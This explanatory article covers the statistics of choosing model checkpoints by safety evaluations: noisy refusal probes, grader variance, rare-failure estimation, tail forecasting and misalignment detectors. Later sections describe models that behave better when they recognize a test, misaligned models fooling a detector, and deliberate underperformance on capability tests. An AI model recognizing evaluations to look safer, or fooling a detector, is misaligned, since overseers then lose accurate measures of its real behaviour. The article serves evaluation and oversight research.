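Since checkpoints are hard to rank by safety score, a developer may set a safety threshold and choose the most capable checkpoint that meets it. Suppose a checkpoint passes if it fails on at most 6 of 300 prompts, a rate of 2%. A checkpoint with a true failure rate of 3% has a 20% chance of passing. When it passes, its measured rate averages 1.7%, so the developer can't tell from the score that it passed by luck.

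Suppose there are ten checkpoints, and the five most capable have a true failure rate of 3% while the rest have a rate of 1%. If we again treat their results as independent, at least one of the riskier five will pass with probability 68%, and the developer will then choose a risky checkpoint because it is more capable. Retesting causes the same problem. If a developer gives one 3% checkpoint up to five fresh tests and stops at the first pass, the checkpoint also has a 68% chance of passing. The developer should instead fix the number of tests in advance and pool all the results.

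A safety margin reduces this risk. The developer can require the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be below 2%, instead of requiring the measured rate to be at most 2%. This allows at most one failure in 300 prompts or 15 in 1,200.

| Rule for passing | A 1% checkpoint passes | A 3% checkpoint passes | At least one of five 3% checkpoints passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 6 failures in 300 | 97% | 20% | 68% |
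| At most 1 failure in 300 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| At most 15 failures in 1,200 | 85% | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |

With 300 prompts, the margin rejects nearly all the risky checkpoints, but also four in five of the good ones. Larger tests avoid most of these mistaken rejections.

The margin also changes which error the developer guards against. When testing capability, developers usually assume that the candidate is no better than the incumbent until they have evidence that it is. If they test safety the same way, by looking for a significant increase in failures, a small evaluation will miss most increases and the candidate will pass for lack of evidence. When missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm, the developer should assume that the candidate is unsafe until the upper bound on its failure rate, or on the increase, is low enough.

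### A loss of refusals that did not reproduce

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu and colleagues checked whether self-training on mathematics made their models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their first probe had only 10 prompts, so the apparent 10-point fall in refusals over training was a difference of one prompt. The refusal rate had also moved both up and down between checkpoints. The fall was still easy to believe because other researchers had reported the same kind of damage.

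They then wrote 50 prompts, with five or six in each of nine categories such as fraud and self-harm, and sampled four responses to each. They ran this probe three times on the same stored checkpoints, so any difference between the runs had to come from the measurement.

| Self-training method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Majority vote | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

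The table gives the change in refusals in percentage points. The 95% interval for the fall of 11.5 points is −19.6 to −3.4, so a researcher who had done only that run could have reported significant damage to safety. The runs before and after it showed almost no change. All three used the same prompts, and the results would probably have differed more with a new set of prompts each time.

Treating the 200 responses as independent gave a standard error of 3.2 to 3.5 points. Grouping them by prompt raised it to between 4.4 and 5.7. With that much noise, the smallest change the probe could detect 80% of the time was about 11 points. Xu and colleagues therefore conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, which could still include real harm. They recommend adding prompts rather than responses. If the noise per prompt stayed the same, detecting a change of 5 points would take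 about 240 prompts, and a change of 2 points about 1,500.

Their grader is also flawed because it counted a response as a refusal only if a standard refusal phrase appeared in the first 400 characters. A model that learned to deflect requests politely without those phrases would appear to refuse less often, and repeating the probe would not correct this.

### Responses and graders

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much refusals vary when the weights stay the same. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five sampling seeds. A language model graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one grade. Even at temperature zero, the grade changed between seeds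 on 5% to 12% of requests.

Some of this variation came from the graders. Two graders agreed on 89% of the responses they both graded, and changing the grader moved one model's share of unstable requests from 27% to 32%. Instability also varied by type of request. By Larsen's rough classification, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were highly unstable, compared with none of those about self-harm. So an overall refusal rate can depend heavily on how many borderline copyright requests a test contains, and a checkpoint may appear safer only because it handles those requests differently.

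Developers sometimes test several snapshots of a model together. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of one such check, which looked for deliberate underperformance and refusals in dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a version trained only to be helpful, and had another model grade them. Pooling snapshots is a reasonable way to look for a problem that might appear anywhere in training, but it provides less evidence about the model users will get. If each snapshot supplied 250 transcripts and none showed the problem, the upper bound on the final model's rate would be 1.2%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 transcripts from that model would give.

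A developer who keeps adjusting a model to improve its safety scores also needs held-out tests. Anthropic described one arrangement on its Alignment Science Blog in August 2026. For each kind of failure, an automated researcher tries to improve the score on three to five benchmarks, while other benchmarks are held out. A third set of benchmarks tests whether the model has lost capability.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

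Drawing more responses to each prompt can uncover failures that a single response misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer with one greedy response, and the share that did so at least once in 10,000 sampled responses.

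| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the Qwen model until each had answered about 1,000 times, and then the Qwen model looked safer. Which ranking to use depends on how many times people ask. The average failure rate matters most if most users ask once, but the chance of at least one failure matters more when someone can keep asking, because one is all they need.

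Sampling 10,000 responses to every prompt for every checkpoint is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for having done so:

1. They create the unsafe version by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely.
2. They sample responses from this version, and a grader marks the harmful ones.
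3. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. If the unsafe version is 200 times as likely to give that response, it counts as 1/200 of a failure.
4. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of responses, estimates the original model's failure rate on that prompt.

The method's estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the weights, which developers have when choosing among their own checkpoints.

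It can still miss failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which develops a related method, warns that if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, a few responses will carry very large weights and make the estimate unstable. Selection makes this worse because if a developer estimates failure rates for 20 checkpoints and keeps the lowest, the chosen checkpoint's main failures may never have appeared in the sample. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using a second model by sampling only from the original and repeatedly shifting their budget to partial responses that seem to be heading towards a failure.

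Accurate estimates for one set of prompts are not enough to predict how a model will behave on others. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways. Phi-4's estimated failure rate on one request was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address that gap by extrapolating from a small test to a much larger number of queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of forecasting from estimating the probability of one particular rare event. Jones and colleagues start with each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. They then convert it to a score,

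ψ = −log(−log p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, using the fact that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls roughly in a straight line when ψ is large. Extending the line predicts the worst query in a larger set.

For example, suppose the top 1% of queries in a test have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If that continues, the exponent will be 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then elicit a failure about 1.7% of the time, even if no query in the test produced one.

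In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because sampling and grading whole responses would have taken too much compute.

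A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to worry but too coarse for choosing between similar checkpoints. Jones and colleagues also used forecasts to choose which of two models would write the more effective attack for a given cost. The choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true values differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts depend on only ten queries and assume that future queries will resemble those in the test, which is doubtful if attackers adapt to the model.

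### Models that recognize a test

All these methods reduce or account for luck, but none of them corrects the score of a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose two checkpoints each fail on 2% of real requests. One recognizes half of the test prompts as tests, the other recognizes 90%, and neither fails on a prompt it recognizes. As the developer adds more test prompts, their measured failure rates will approach 1% and 0.2% rather than 2%.

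On 300 prompts, the first checkpoint has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures and the second has a 55% chance. Selection therefore favors the checkpoint that is better at recognizing tests, and a larger evaluation makes that choice more certain. The rule of three still gives a valid bound, but only on the failure rate under test conditions.

To find such an error, the developer has to change the conditions, for example by using requests from real use or by monitoring the model after release. Kaur also recommends running the evaluation on a model known to have the fault, to see how often the evaluation catches it. But the result will be too optimistic if the checkpoint under test is better than that model at recognizing when it is being evaluated. A 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expresses uncertainty about whether current methods alone could reliably catch a misaligned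 frontier model about a year later.

### Selecting with a misalignment detector

A misalignment detector tests whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. According to a 2025 argument, using a detector to select among finished models is much safer than training a model to pass it.

Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, of which 10% would produce an aligned one. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains a model from a random idea, discards it if it fails and tries another idea, then

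chance that a model which passes is aligned = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalize failing the detector. If a small change to a misaligned model's weights can fool the detector, training will probably find that change, and the chance that the final model is aligned may stay near 10%. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the assumptions, this 10% is a judgment about how training behaves.

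The benefit of selection depends on how many ideas work and how much more likely an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. If only 1% of ideas work and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. The ideas may also succeed or fail together. If alignment is so hard that none of them works, every model that passes is misaligned. In practice, developers also use earlier results to decide what to try next, so information about the detector reaches later models.

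*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a 2025 reply, disputes the claim that holding a detector back from training is always better. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals correlated with alignment, and that some signals are more useful in training and others when held back. A developer can still use a held-back signal to measure alignment, but may have to discard and retrain more models. This weakens the case for a universal rule, though a developer who trains on every available signal has no independent check left.

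The argument applies less well to checkpoints than to separate training ideas. Neighbouring checkpoints come from the same idea and have nearly the same weights, so if one fails the detector and the next passes, the second may have changed just enough to pass without becoming aligned. The argument doesn't apply at all to population-based training or evolution strategies if the detector's result is part of the score, because that amounts to training against the detector.

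Whether repeated testing helps depends on the pass rule and on whether the detector's errors are independent between runs. If they are, requiring two passes raises the chance that an accepted model is aligned from 50% to 90% in the first example, while accepting a model that passes any of three attempts lowers it to 29%. If a misaligned model passes because it recognizes the test, it will pass again, so a second run adds no information.
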